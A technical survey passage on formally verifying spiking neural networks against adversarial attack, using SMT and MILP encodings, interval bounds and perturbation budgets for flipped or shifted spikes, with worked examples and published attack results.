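# Verifying spiking neural networks against adversarial attack with SMT constraints and interval bounds

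## What a spiking network computes and what a verifier checks

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose neurons exchange binary pulses, or spikes, over a series of time steps. Unlike a conventional neuron, which outputs a real number once and stores nothing, a spiking neuron keeps a running total of its input across time steps and stays silent until the total reaches a threshold. SNNs are attractive because they use little energy. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) attributes this partly to the simplicity of the spike. Most neurons are silent most of the time, and when a spike arrives, the hardware only has to read the connection's weight instead of multiplying two high-precision numbers, as a conventional network would.

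Formally verifying a network means proving, from its weights and rules, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For adversarial attack, the property is that no small, deliberate change to an input alters the network's decision. The proof is about the network's exact arithmetic, so this section starts there.

### One neuron, step by step

Spiking networks are usually built from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The neuron's membrane potential behaves like the voltage on a capacitor that charges with incoming current and leaks through a resistor: τ·du/dt = −u + R·I, where u is the potential, I the current, R the resistance and τ a constant that sets how slowly the charge drains. On a digital computer, time advances in steps. At each step, the neuron multiplies its old potential by a fraction β to account for the leak, then adds the new input.

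Nguyen, Araya and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Spike?*, give a formal definition of the resulting network. For a single neuron, with the potential before the threshold test written separately as v, it comes to three lines:

v(t) = β·u(t−1) + Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ(t) + c

s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

u(t) = v(t) − θ·s(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if input neuron i spikes at step t and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that connection, c is a constant bias, θ is the threshold and s(t) is the neuron's own output. The last line is the reset, which subtracts θ from the potential of a neuron that has just spiked. When β = 1, the potential does not leak and the model is a plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

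An example neuron has threshold 1, β = 0.5, no bias and two inputs. Input A has weight 0.8. Input B has weight −0.5, so its spikes lower the neuron's membrane potential.

| Step | Input spikes | Carried over | Weighted input | v | Spike? | u after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no | 0.8 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes | 0.2 |
| 3 | A and B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 |
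| 4 | A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | yes | 0 |

The neuron receives the same input at steps 1, 2 and 4, but it is silent at step 1 and spikes at steps 2 and 4. Whether it spikes depends on its history, so a verifier has to track each neuron's history at every step.

Small differences between accepted spiking neuron models can also change when a neuron spikes, so a proof about one model does not automatically cover another. *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) explains that reset by subtraction keeps whatever potential is above the threshold. A "hard" reset instead returns the potential to a fixed value such as zero. With a hard reset to zero, the neuron in the table would start step 3 at zero, reach only 0.95 at step 4 and miss its second spike. Eshraghian and colleagues use subtraction, but they require the potential to strictly exceed the threshold,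 and they subtract θ one step later, after the leak has acted. On the same input, their version reaches 0.75 at step 4 and also does not spike.

An attacker would target the fourth step, where the potential is exactly at the threshold and the slightest reduction would stop the neuron from spiking. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies such threshold-neighbouring neurons as the main limit on the robustness of directly trained spiking networks, because minor disturbances flip them from one state to the other. A change at one step can also affect later steps. If an attacker deletes A's spike at step 1, the potential becomes 0, 0.8, 0.7, 1.15, and the neuron spikes once instead of twice, first spiking at step 4 instead of step 2.

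### From data to spikes, and from spikes to a decision

Images and sensor readings usually arrive as numbers, which must be converted into spikes. Under rate encoding, the input value sets the probability of a spike at each time step. A pixel of brightness 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, spikes with probability 0.8 at each step, independently of the other steps. Over five steps, it produces five spikes about 33% of the time, four about 41% of the time, and three or fewer about 26% of the time.

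Temporal encoding (also "latency encoding") represents a value by the time of a single spike, with larger values spiking earlier. With a simple linear rule over five steps, a pixel of 0.8 would spike at step 2 and a pixel of 0.2 at step 4. This encoding involves no randomness and produces far fewer spikes. In *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, Seong, Kim and Ko (2024) verify networks that use both encodings, and note that temporal encoding saves power but generally makes training harder.

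Rate encoding is random, so one image can become many different spike trains, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may lead to entirely different predictions. A verifier that works on spike trains therefore takes one train as its reference input. Its result covers only that train and the allowed changes to it, so a second train drawn from the same image must be checked separately.

Input can also reach the network in other ways. Many current networks receive the real-valued input directly at every step, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as now standard practice. Delta modulation emits a spike only when the input changes enough. Sigma-delta networks apply a similar idea throughout, with neurons sending each other changes in value.

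A classifier has one output neuron per class and chooses a class by comparing their spikes. The rate readout picks the neuron with the most spikes over the whole run, and the first-spike readout picks the neuron that spikes earliest. The two can disagree about the same output. If neuron P spikes at steps 2 and 4 and neuron Q spikes at steps 3, 4 and 5, the rate readout picks Q and the first-spike readout picks P. Seong and colleagues use the rate readout with rate-encoded inputs and the first-spike readout with temporally encoded inputs.

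Neither rule covers every case. Two neurons may tie, and an output neuron may never spike, leaving no first spike to compare. Nguyen and colleagues give a silent neuron a value chosen beforehand, for instance one step past the end of the run. Seong and colleagues assign it the last time step, which makes it indistinguishable from a neuron that spikes then. Their robustness condition also requires every other output neuron to spike strictly later than the predicted class's neuron, so a tie counts as a failure. Ties can easily occur with only five time steps.

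### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network changes its decision. For images in conventional networks, "slightly" often means that no pixel changes by more than a small amount δ. Das (2025), in *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks*, writes this as ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, where x₀ is the original image and x the altered one. A spike train contains only zeros and ones, so its values cannot change by a small real amount. An attacker instead flips spikes on or off, or shifts them in time, and the perturbation budget limits the number of flips or the amount of shifting.

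Write B(x₀) for the set of inputs within the budget around x₀, and N(x) for the network's decision on x. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x in B(x₀).

Local robustness concerns one input and its neighbourhood, so proving it there does not prove it for the next input. Global robustness would require stability across the whole input space, which is much harder to establish. Local robustness also does not imply that the decision is right. A network that misreads a handwritten 4 as a 9, and still does so under every allowed change, is locally robust at that image.

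Testing can refute this property but rarely establish it. Suppose the input has ten neurons and five time steps, which gives 50 places where a spike may occur, and the attacker may flip up to five of them. There are then 2,369,935 altered inputs. If a tester tries 100,000 of them and finds no change of decision, more than 2.2 million remain, and a single successful attack among them would disprove robustness. More sophisticated searches follow the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input does the most damage. But the spike function jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope, so a gradient search needs a smooth approximation of it. If the search finds no attack, the reason may be either a poor approximation or a robust network.

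A proof must cover every allowed input. If there are finitely many spike inputs, one can in principle run the network on each of them. Seong and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this and stops at the first altered input that changes the decision. An SMT solver can instead check whole sets of inputs at once.

### Asking a solver for an attack

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any choice of values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. If so, it returns SAT and can supply the values. Otherwise, it returns UNSAT. The "theories" are the kinds of mathematics that may appear in the formula. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used linear real arithmetic with Microsoft Research's solver Z3. In that theory, a formula may add real variables, multiply them by constants,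 compare the results, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but it may not multiply one variable by another.

Spiking networks fit this restriction well. After training, the weights are constants, and the neuron uses them only in additions and comparisons. In a related result for the whole network, Nguyen and colleagues prove that with a constant real-valued input, the output is constant on each of a finite number of regions with flat boundaries.

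Return to the neuron with inputs A and B, at a step when A spikes, B does not, and the potential carried over is 0.7. The potential reaches 1.5 and the neuron spikes. Could an attacker who controls only B prevent it? As a formula, with a and b standing for the two input spikes and p for the potential:

a = 1 and (b = 0 or b = 1)

p = 0.7 + 0.8·a − 0.5·b

p < 1

The first line describes the attacker's budget, the second the neuron, and the third the outcome the attacker wants. Substituting a = 1 into the second line gives p = 1.5 − 0.5·b, which is below 1 only if b is greater than 1. The first line rules this out, so the formula is UNSAT and no attack exists.

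Replacing 0.7 with 0.2, the amount carried into step 4 of the table, changes the potential to 1 − 0.5·b, which is below 1 when b = 1. The solver returns SAT with values that describe the attack, in which an added spike at B lowers the potential to 0.5.

Both queries ask for a violation, which can look backwards when the aim is to show robustness. The reason is that robustness is a claim about every allowed input, while a solver looks for one. Asking it for an allowed input on which the decision stays the same would be useless, since the unaltered input already qualifies and the answer would always be SAT. The verifier negates the claim instead. "Every allowed input keeps the decision" is false exactly when some allowed input changes it, so the query takes the form

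(x is within the budget) and (the network's equations hold) and (the decision differs from the original).

UNSAT then means that the network is robust at this input, and SAT means that it is not.

For a network with real-valued outputs y, Das writes the third part of the query, misclassification, as the inequalities y[i₀] ≤ y[i] joined by "or", where i₀ is the correct class. The index i must skip i₀, because y[i₀] ≤ y[i₀] is always true and would make the whole third part true, so every network would appear vulnerable.

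In practice, a solver may also run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer. This outcome leaves the question undecided and does not count as a weak form of UNSAT.

### Interval bounds, and what a method can promise

If each input to a neuron's weighted sum lies between known limits, interval arithmetic gives limits for the sum. These limits may be enough to determine whether the neuron can spike, without using a solver.

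The one trap is the sign of the weight. Let b lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Multiplying by a positive weight keeps the order of the ends: 0.5·b lies between 0 and 0.5. Multiplying by −0.5 reverses it. The lower limit of b now gives the upper limit of the product, which is 0, and the upper limit of b gives the lower one, which is −0.5. For a sum of several inputs, with input i between lᵢ and hᵢ, the rule is:

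lower limit = (sum of wᵢ·lᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢ·hᵢ over negative weights)

upper limit = (sum of wᵢ·hᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢ·lᵢ over negative weights)

If A spikes, b is between 0 and 1, and 0.7 is carried over, the potential lies between 1.0 and 1.5. Even the lower limit reaches the threshold, so the neuron must spike whatever the attacker does with B. If 0.2 is carried over instead, the potential lies between 0.5 and 1.0. Some values in this interval reach the threshold and others don't, so the bound alone does not determine whether the neuron spikes.

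Passing such intervals from layer to layer is a well-known way of certifying conventional networks. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, had to adapt it for spiking networks because their neurons behave differently and their inputs take a different form. The method takes little computation because it treats every quantity separately, but this can also make its bounds too wide. If two hidden neurons always spike together, and an output neuron receives the first with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, their contributions cancel exactly. Interval arithmetic does not track the link between the two neurons, so it gives a range from −1 to 1.

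A verification method is sound if it never classifies a vulnerable network as robust, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Correct interval bounds are sound but not complete, because they may be too wide to prove that a robust network's decision cannot change. A random search for attacks is not sound if finding nothing is taken to mean that the network is robust. An SMT query that reproduces the network's arithmetic exactly can be both sound and complete, and Seong and colleagues claim that their encoding is. These guarantees apply to the network only as far as the formula matches it, and a formula that uses "greater than θ" where the device uses "at least θ" describes a different neuron.

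A verifier can also add the interval bounds to the solver's query as extra constraints. Correct bounds exclude no value that the network could produce, so they leave the solver less to search without changing its answer. Incorrect bounds can rule out a real attack. In the query with 0.2 carried over, for example, forgetting to swap the ends of the interval for the negative weight gives the potential a lower limit of 1.0 and an upper limit of 0.5. No number satisfies both limits, so the solver returns UNSAT, and the neuron passes as robust even though one extra spike can silence it.

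## Why safety-critical spiking networks need their own verification

Engineers want to use spiking networks in low-power devices, some of which control machines that can hurt people. Chips that run spiking networks directly, called neuromorphic chips, already exist. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun et al., 2025) lists four low-power examples: TrueNorth, Loihi, Tianjic and Darwin.

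There is much less evidence that anyone relies on such a network for a safety-critical decision. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) write that some safety-critical systems already use spiking networks, but the two works they cite are about modelling and verification methods. Their own controllers, for pendulums and a car's adaptive cruise control, are best read as proposals, because they are benchmark networks that they tested on an ordinary computer with an assumed running time for each step.

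### Does a converted controller stay safe?

A controller reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and sends back a command. A popular way to obtain a spiking controller is to train a conventional network and convert it. Even if the conventional network has been verified, the spiking version may not be safe.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on five controllers. Their conversion tool keeps the original weights and replaces each neuron with a spiking one whose spikes can have any whole-number size. For example, with a threshold of 1 and a potential of 4.6, the neuron sends a spike of size 4 and keeps 0.6. The spiking network receives the same reading at every time step and averages its output over the run, so more steps usually bring its output closer to the original network's.

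They checked whether the spiking network's commands stay within the range that the conventional controller could give from a set of starting states. For each number of time steps, they measured the average error between the two networks. Once the error was small enough, they simulated random inputs to look for a violation. If they found none, they wrote the network and the violation as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gave it to the solver Gurobi. If the MILP has no solution, no input in the set violates the range, just as with an UNSAT answer from an SMT solver.

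| Controller | Time steps checked | Result | Range of the original | Range of the spiking version at the most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 10 | safe | −15.509 to 15.345 | inside the original range |
| Double pendulum (two outputs) | 6 | safe | −5.866 to −3.693; −6.358 to −3.417 | inside the original ranges |
| Single pendulum | 4 to 20 | violated every time | −0.781 to −0.543 | −0.781 to −0.510 |
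| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 3 to 5 | violated every time | −1.460 to −0.732 | −1.466 to −0.664 |
| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | 3 to 5 | violated every time | −8.820 to −6.850 | −8.901 to −6.787 |

Three of the five spiking controllers gave commands that the originals could not. The larger cruise controller did so even though its mean squared error at five steps was only 0.00024. "Violated" means that a controller left the range of the original network's outputs, not that a car would crash, and the procedure lets a designer accept a wider range. Still, the result shows that a proof about the conventional network can fail to hold for its converted version.

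These checks cover a single control step. In operation, the controller runs in a closed loop, where each command changes the plant and the plant's new state becomes the controller's next input. Commands that are each within the safe range could still, over several steps, tip a pendulum over. Gupta and colleagues leave the full loop to future work. Their encoding also starts every membrane potential at zero, so it describes a controller that resets before each reading. If the network kept its potentials between readings, the verifier would have to allow for many possible starting potentials.

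According to Gupta and colleagues, *Model Based Verification of Spiking Neural Networks in Cyber Physical Systems* (Pradhan, King and colleagues, 2023) models both the plant and the spiking controller as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and expresses safety as a query about the combined model. Its networks use leaky integrate-and-fire, quadratic integrate-and-fire and Izhikevich neurons. Pradhan, King and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly and suggest statistical verification as an alternative, which estimates the likelihood of a violation from many simulated runs but does not prove that the system is safe.

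None of this work involves an attacker. The inputs vary because the plant may start in different states, whereas an attacker would look for the input that does the most damage.

### What attacks have achieved

Most published attacks are on image classifiers. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each pixel should increase the error, then changes every pixel once by the full amount allowed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many smaller changes of this kind and keeps their total within the same limit. A common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps on a pixel's brightness scale.

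Wang and colleagues attacked a spiking network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 93.32% of the images correctly without an attack, 14.05% under FGSM and none under seven steps of PGD. They identified neurons close to the threshold as the weak point, and their defence penalises potentials near the threshold during training and adds noise to the neurons. With this defence, accuracy was 51.40% under FGSM, 11.67% under seven steps of PGD and 0.45% under forty. Accuracy under forty steps reached 33.13% only when they combined the defence with training on attacked images.

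Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, started from a conventional network already trained to resist attack. They removed 90% of its connections, converted it to a spiking network and trained it further on attacked images. It classified 89.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under their strongest gradient attack, accuracy was 62.6% at a perturbation limit of 2/255, 47.9% at 4/255 and 21.1% at 8/255. Two equally sparse networks that they trained as spiking networks from the start did worse, with 8.8% and 7.1% at 8/255.

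Such figures do not show that spikes give natural protection. The sparse conventional network kept 79.5% at 2/255, well above its spiking version, but fell to 19.3% at 8/255, slightly below the spiking version. Schmolli and colleagues caution that gradient attacks on the two kinds of network are not directly comparable. They also used an attack that only queries the network and needs no gradients. After 5,000 queries at 8/255, the spiking network kept 36.3% and the conventional one 32.7%.

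An attacker can do damage with far fewer changes when the input consists of spikes. Event cameras record changes in brightness at individual pixels, and many systems collect these events into frames of zeros and ones. Gradient attacks produce small real-valued changes, which cannot be applied directly to such frames. Lun and colleagues therefore use the gradient to select the most promising pixels, then measure how flipping them affects the network's output. Once the network's decision changes, their method undoes unnecessary flips. It succeeded on 82% of attempts on an event-camera version of CIFAR-10 while changing 0.24% of the pixels.

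An attacker may only need to change the timing of spikes. The attack in *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) moves spikes in time but keeps their number and size the same.

Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested very small timing changes on a classifier that recognises 35 spoken commands. Its input gives the number of events in each of 140 frequency features for every 5-millisecond interval. For each of 100 recordings, Dikmen tried every way of moving a single event to the interval just before or after, and ran the network on all 725,070 altered inputs.

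Average accuracy doesn't show whether an alteration can make the network misclassify a recording it originally got right. The network classified 84 of the 100 recordings correctly, but 13 of those 84 had at least one alteration that made it wrong. If one alteration of each recording is chosen at random, expected accuracy still rises slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because 9,031 alterations corrected a mistake and only 5,157 introduced one. Another 11,632 replaced one wrong answer with another.

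Five recordings accounted for 93.21% of the harmful alterations. Dikmen found no reliable difference in how these alterations were concentrated between early and late parts of the recordings. The study covers only one trained network and 100 recordings, so the proportion of vulnerable recordings could be quite different for other networks or recordings. However, it shows as conclusively as a formal proof that the other 71 recordings classified correctly are locally robust to every one-event shift, at least for the version of the software that Dikmen ran.

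### Why a failed attack proves little

Such exhaustive tests are possible only when the budget is very small. For larger budgets, testers usually rely on gradient attacks. The spike function has no useful slope for these attacks to follow, so the attacker runs the network normally but replaces the gradient of each spike with a surrogate gradient, taken from a smoother function.

One common substitute has the shape of a triangle centred on the threshold:

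g(v) = max(0, γ − |v − θ|) / γ²

Here v is the potential, θ the threshold and γ the half-width of the triangle. The example neuron from the previous section has threshold 1 and stayed silent at step 1, when its potential was 0.8, and at step 3, when its potential was 0.4. It was much closer to spiking at step 1, which would be useful for an attacker to know.

| Half-width γ | Substitute gradient at 0.8 | Substitute gradient at 0.4 |
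|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

With the narrow triangle, step 3 disappears from the attacker's calculation. If this happens to most neurons, almost no gradient reaches the input, a problem Lun and colleagues call gradient vanishing. With the wide triangle, the two steps look nearly the same, although one needs three times as much extra potential as the other. They call this gradient mismatch. Either problem can make an attack fail on a network that is easy to break.

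Schmolli and colleagues measured how much this matters. They attacked the same converted network with FGSM at 8/255, changing only the substitute gradient:

| Attacker's substitute gradient | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 89.5% |
| Gradient of 1 everywhere | 88.83% |
| Narrow rectangle | 87.82% |
| Wide triangle (γ = 3) | 75.65% |
| Triangle used in training (γ = 1) | 54.81% |
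| Best single choice (an exponential curve) | 50.40% |
| All 19 choices, counting any success | 41.1% |

A tester who used the first of these substitutes would conclude that the network was almost immune. Many studies attack with the same substitute they used for training, which here overstates accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points compared with trying all 19. Even the best single substitute missed about 9% of the images, which the attacker could break with another one. FGSM also takes only one step, and the stronger attack reduced the network's accuracy to 21.1% with the same limit on pixel changes.

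*Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) compared seven substitutes and found that the choice greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. The worst choice varied between experiments, so an attacker cannot simply avoid one bad function. Lun and colleagues instead fit the substitute to the network under attack, using a bell curve centred slightly above the threshold, with a width that matches the spread of the network's membrane potentials. With this curve, they report a 100% success rate on ImageNet, a large image dataset, without knowing which substitute the network's designers had used in training.

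Some defences may make this problem worse. Wang and colleagues' defence moves potentials away from the threshold, where most substitute gradients are largest. This should make the neurons harder to flip, but it also weakens the gradients that the attacker follows, so the measured improvement may partly reflect a weaker attack. Their main tests include more advanced gradient attacks and allow for the noise in the neurons, but do not vary the substitute gradient.

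Dikmen had already tried every alteration, so he could check what a more limited search would have missed. With 100 alterations per correct recording, random sampling would find 7.61 of the 13 vulnerable recordings on average, while ranking alterations by a substitute gradient found seven. With 1,000 per recording, random sampling would find 10.30 on average and the gradient ranking found 11. One recording had a single harmful alteration among 6,941. To find all 13 with the gradient ranking, a tester would have had to try 73.45% of the alterations to the 84 correct recordings. Dikmen ranked the alterations only once for each recording. An attack that recalculated the gradient as it went along might do better, but it still could not show that a recording was safe.

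### Three differences from a conventional network

A proof avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on finding the right attack. But a verifier built for conventional networks may not work on spiking networks, because the two differ in three ways that affect verification.

A spiking network carries state from one time step to the next, so a verifier has to represent every neuron once per step and link the copies through their membrane potentials. The double-pendulum controller has 50 hidden neurons. In the conventional version, each uses the ReLU function, which outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one, so the verifier has 50 either-or cases to consider. The spiking version runs for six steps, which makes 300 cases, and Gupta and colleagues also need a whole-number variable for the size of each spike.

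A spiking neuron's output jumps by a whole spike at its threshold. A ReLU has no such jump, because its two rules (output zero, or output the sum) give the same result at a sum of zero, so a tiny change in the input causes only a tiny change in the output. Many methods for conventional networks rely on this continuity. A verifier for spiking networks must also be exact about what happens at the threshold. MILP solvers cannot express "strictly less than", so Gupta and colleagues add a small constant to keep the two cases apart. They state its value as −∞, which is probably a misprint. Taken literally, it would let the model's neurons send smaller spikes than real ones. The solver could then report violations that cannot happen, but the two "safe" results would still hold.

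The input to a spiking network may also be binary or timed, whereas verifiers for conventional networks typically let each input value vary independently between two limits. In the previous section's example, an attacker who could flip up to five of 50 spike positions had 2,369,935 altered inputs to choose from. If the verifier lets each position take any value from 0 to 1, it must consider every possible spike train, about 10¹⁵ of them, as well as fractional spikes that no attacker could send. Any network that can give more than one answer would then fail verification, so the verifier must be able to count the flips.

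This last difference depends on the system. The controllers above receive real numbers, so a conventional input range suits them. Lun and colleagues note that Tianjic and Loihi 2 can process such multi-bit inputs, but most neuromorphic processors accept only binary spikes.

### Can conventional methods transfer?

Despite these differences, verification methods for conventional networks can work to some extent on spiking networks that use standard integrate-and-fire neurons.

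Take one neuron with threshold 1 and β = 0.5 that receives the same input x, zero or more, at two time steps. At step 1, its potential is x, so it spikes if x is at least 1. If it stays silent, its potential at step 2 is 0.5x + x = 1.5x. If it spikes, the reset leaves x − 1, and the potential at step 2 is 0.5(x − 1) + x = 1.5x − 0.5. There are three possible outcomes:

| Input | Spikes | Potential at step 2, before reset |
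|---|---|---|
| x below 2/3 | none | 1.5x |
| x from 2/3 up to, but not including, 1 | step 2 only | 1.5x |
| x at least 1 | both steps | 1.5x − 0.5 |

Within each row, the potential is a linear formula. As x reaches 1, the potential at step 2 drops suddenly from almost 1.5 to 1.0. The neuron is therefore piecewise linear with jumps, and so is a whole network of such neurons over a fixed number of steps. The network has finitely many spike patterns, each with its own linear formulas, so an SMT or MILP solver can handle them exactly.

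A method still has to be adapted to account for the jumps. Wang and colleagues also treat each spike pattern as a separate linear formula, and they estimate an attack's greatest effect from the steepest slope among these formulas. In the example, increasing x from 0.66 to 0.67 adds an output spike. Their estimate gives zero effect for any small attack, however, because the number of output spikes is constant within each row and so its slope is always zero.

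There is already evidence that adapted methods work. Gupta and colleagues describe their encoding as an extension of MILP models for conventional networks, with new constraints for spikes and stored potential. Liang and colleagues adapted interval bounds to train spiking networks with certified robustness.

The argument assumes a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't cover a controller that runs indefinitely without resetting. It also assumes linear neuron dynamics. Quadratic integrate-and-fire and Izhikevich neurons, two of the models that Pradhan and colleagues used, square the membrane potential, which takes them outside linear arithmetic. If neurons are deliberately noisy, the same input can produce different decisions, so the property has to be stated in terms of probabilities.

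For the standard neurons, the main obstacles are tools and computing time. Someone has to write the time steps, the jumps and the spike budget in a form the solver accepts, and the solver then has to finish. Gupta and colleagues timed their full procedure, including the search for the actual output range, on the single-pendulum controller, which has 50 hidden neurons. It took 0.187 seconds at four time steps and 9,963 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours, at 20 steps, though the increase was not steady.

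## Stating which perturbations the network must withstand

Before a solver can search for an attack, someone must specify which altered inputs are allowed. A proof covers only those inputs. A useful perturbation budget is large enough to include the faults or attacks the system will meet, but small enough that the correct answer is the same for every allowed input. For example, a budget that lets an attacker turn an image of a 4 into a 9 is too large, because the network should then change its decision.

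Researchers have published three perturbation budgets for spiking networks and the related sigma-delta networks. One limits flipped spikes, another limits shifts in spike time, and the third limits changes to the frames of a sequence.

### Flipped spikes

Suppose an input has N neurons and T time steps, and xₙ(t) is 1 if input neuron n spikes at step t and 0 otherwise. The flip budget allows every altered train x̃ of zeros and ones for which

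Σₙ Σₜ |x̃ₙ(t) − xₙ(t)| ≤ Δ.

Each term is 1 where the two trains differ, so the sum counts the flips. Seong and colleagues credit this definition to *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* and use it for rate-encoded inputs.

In practice, a flip is an event that a sensor misses or falsely records, or one that an attacker adds or deletes. The budget counts flips the same at every position, so adding a spike at a completely black pixel counts as one flip, even though a rate encoder would never produce that spike. The budget therefore suits an attacker who tampers with the spikes after encoding better than one who alters the image.

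### Shifted spikes

Flips do not suit temporal encoding, because they would leave an input neuron with no spike or with two. Seong and colleagues therefore let the attacker move spikes instead. If neuron n spikes at step sₙ in the original and s̃ₙ in the altered input, the shift budget is

Σₙ |s̃ₙ − sₙ| ≤ Δ.

With Δ = 2, the attacker may move one spike by two steps or two spikes by one step each.

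The meaning of a spike shift depends on where the spikes come from. If an encoder made them from an image, an earlier spike represents a brighter pixel. With a linear rule over five time steps, a shift of one step corresponds to about a quarter of the brightness range, which is coarse compared with the pixel limits in the previous section. An attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255 moves only the spikes of pixels whose brightness is close to a rounding boundary, but may move many of them at once and exceed a small Δ.

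If the spikes come from an event camera, a shift is a timing error. *Time Is All It Takes* notes that these sensors have noisy timestamps and readout delays, and defines three separate limits on retiming: the largest shift of any one spike, the total shift (the shift budget above), and the number of spikes moved.

A limit per spike suits sensor noise better, because noise can disturb every spike a little. If 784 spikes all arrive one step late, none has moved by more than one step, but the total shift is 784 steps, far more than a proof for Δ = 1 covers. A limit on the number of moved spikes suits an attacker who tampers with a few of them. *Time Is All It Takes* reports an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes on DVS-Gesture, a set of hand gestures recorded with an event camera. Because the attack leaves the number of spikes unchanged, a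 check on event counts or rates would probably miss it.

If a neuron can spike more than once, the perturbation budget must also specify whether a spike can move into a time step that already contains one. *Time Is All It Takes* does not allow two spikes from the same pixel and polarity (brightening or darkening) to share a time step. Dikmen allows events to share an interval because the speech classifier receives event counts instead of zeros and ones. "One spike moved by one step" can therefore describe different sets of inputs in different studies.

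### Changed frames

Sigma-delta networks receive sequences of real-valued frames, so Das combines three limits. An altered sequence is allowed if:

- at most Δ frames differ from the original;
- at most δ values differ within each changed frame;
- no value changes by more than ε.

Das considers faulty sensors that lose pixels or report extra ones. One group of experiments models a dropped frame by setting all its pixels to zero, with δ and ε at 100%. Read literally, these limits let an attacker replace the frame with any picture. A proof would then cover the dropped frame, but a counterexample might need a picture that no camera fault would produce. Some dropped frames would also fall outside the budget. If the camera skips one frame and all the later ones arrive one place early, many frames may differ from the original, but Δ = 1 allows only one to differ.

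Das's separate formulas for the budget's limits correctly count the frames and values that differ, but the combined formula for the solver has "=" in place of "≠". It therefore limits the number of *unchanged* frames. An unchanged frame of 784 pixels also has 784 unchanged values, which exceeds the limit whenever δ is below 784, so every frame would have to change. This is almost certainly a misprint, but a programmer who copied the formula would verify the wrong property.

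Das gives the limits as percentages and rounds fractional values. In a window of four frames, 10% is 0.4 of a frame, which presumably rounds to zero, so no frame may change and every input is robust by definition. All ten sequences in the dropped-frame test did count as robust at this setting. Limits of 20% and 30% both round to one frame, so they are the same test. Stating the limits as whole numbers avoids these problems.

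### When two classes tie

The budget defines what the attacker may do. The property must also define what counts as a changed decision, which is less obvious than it looks because outputs can tie.

Suppose a network with a first-spike readout originally picks one class, and an allowed shift makes a rival class spike at the same step. Whether this is a successful attack depends on the rule for ties:

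| Rule for ties | Predicted 3, tied with 8 | Predicted 8, tied with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rival must spike strictly later | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| A tie keeps the original class | robust | robust |
| The lowest class number wins | robust | attack succeeds |

Under the strict rule, which Seong and colleagues use in their formula, even an unaltered input (Δ = 0) counts as not robust if the original output is already tied. Ties can easily happen with five steps, because each layer delays spikes by one step. With one hidden layer, the ten output neurons have at most three possible spike times.

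Seong and colleagues' exhaustive search, which uses no solver, compares the predicted class before and after the perturbation. If the search breaks ties by class number, it may accept a tie that the formula rejects. The two methods gave the same totals of robust and non-robust inputs wherever they were compared, so ties probably made no difference there.

Under the strict rule, if no allowed input produces even a tie, the decision is safe however the deployed program breaks ties. However, some of the attacks reported under this rule may be harmless, which one can check by running them on that program.

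Das's formula, by contrast, can miss an attack that changes the network's decision. The network labels each frame and the most frequent label wins, but the formula only requires the original label to be at least as frequent as any other. Suppose four frames are labelled 9, 9, 9 and 4, and an attacker turns one of the 9s into a 4. The vote is now tied and the formula still accepts 9, so this attack does not count. A deployed program that chooses the lower digit in a tie would answer 4, so the verdict would be "robust" even though the decision had changed.

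Ties can also occur within a frame, when two output neurons have the same value. The formula again uses "at least", so either label satisfies it. If the solver is free to pick the label while it searches for an attack, it can pick the one that makes the attack succeed. The same formula may therefore count a tie within a frame against the network, but not a tie in the vote.

### How many inputs each budget allows

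An image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Over five time steps, a spike can be flipped in 784 × 5 = 3,920 places, so 3,920 inputs differ from the original by one flip.

With one spike per pixel, a single shift moves one spike a step earlier or later. That gives at most 784 × 2 = 1,568 altered inputs. The true number is usually smaller, because a spike at the first or last step can move in only one direction. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black and spike at the last step, so the number for a typical digit is closer to the minimum of 784.

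When the shifts total exactly two steps, there are 1,227,744 ways to move two spikes by one step each, from 306,936 pairs of pixels and four combinations of directions for each pair. Moving a single spike by two steps adds at most 1,568 more.

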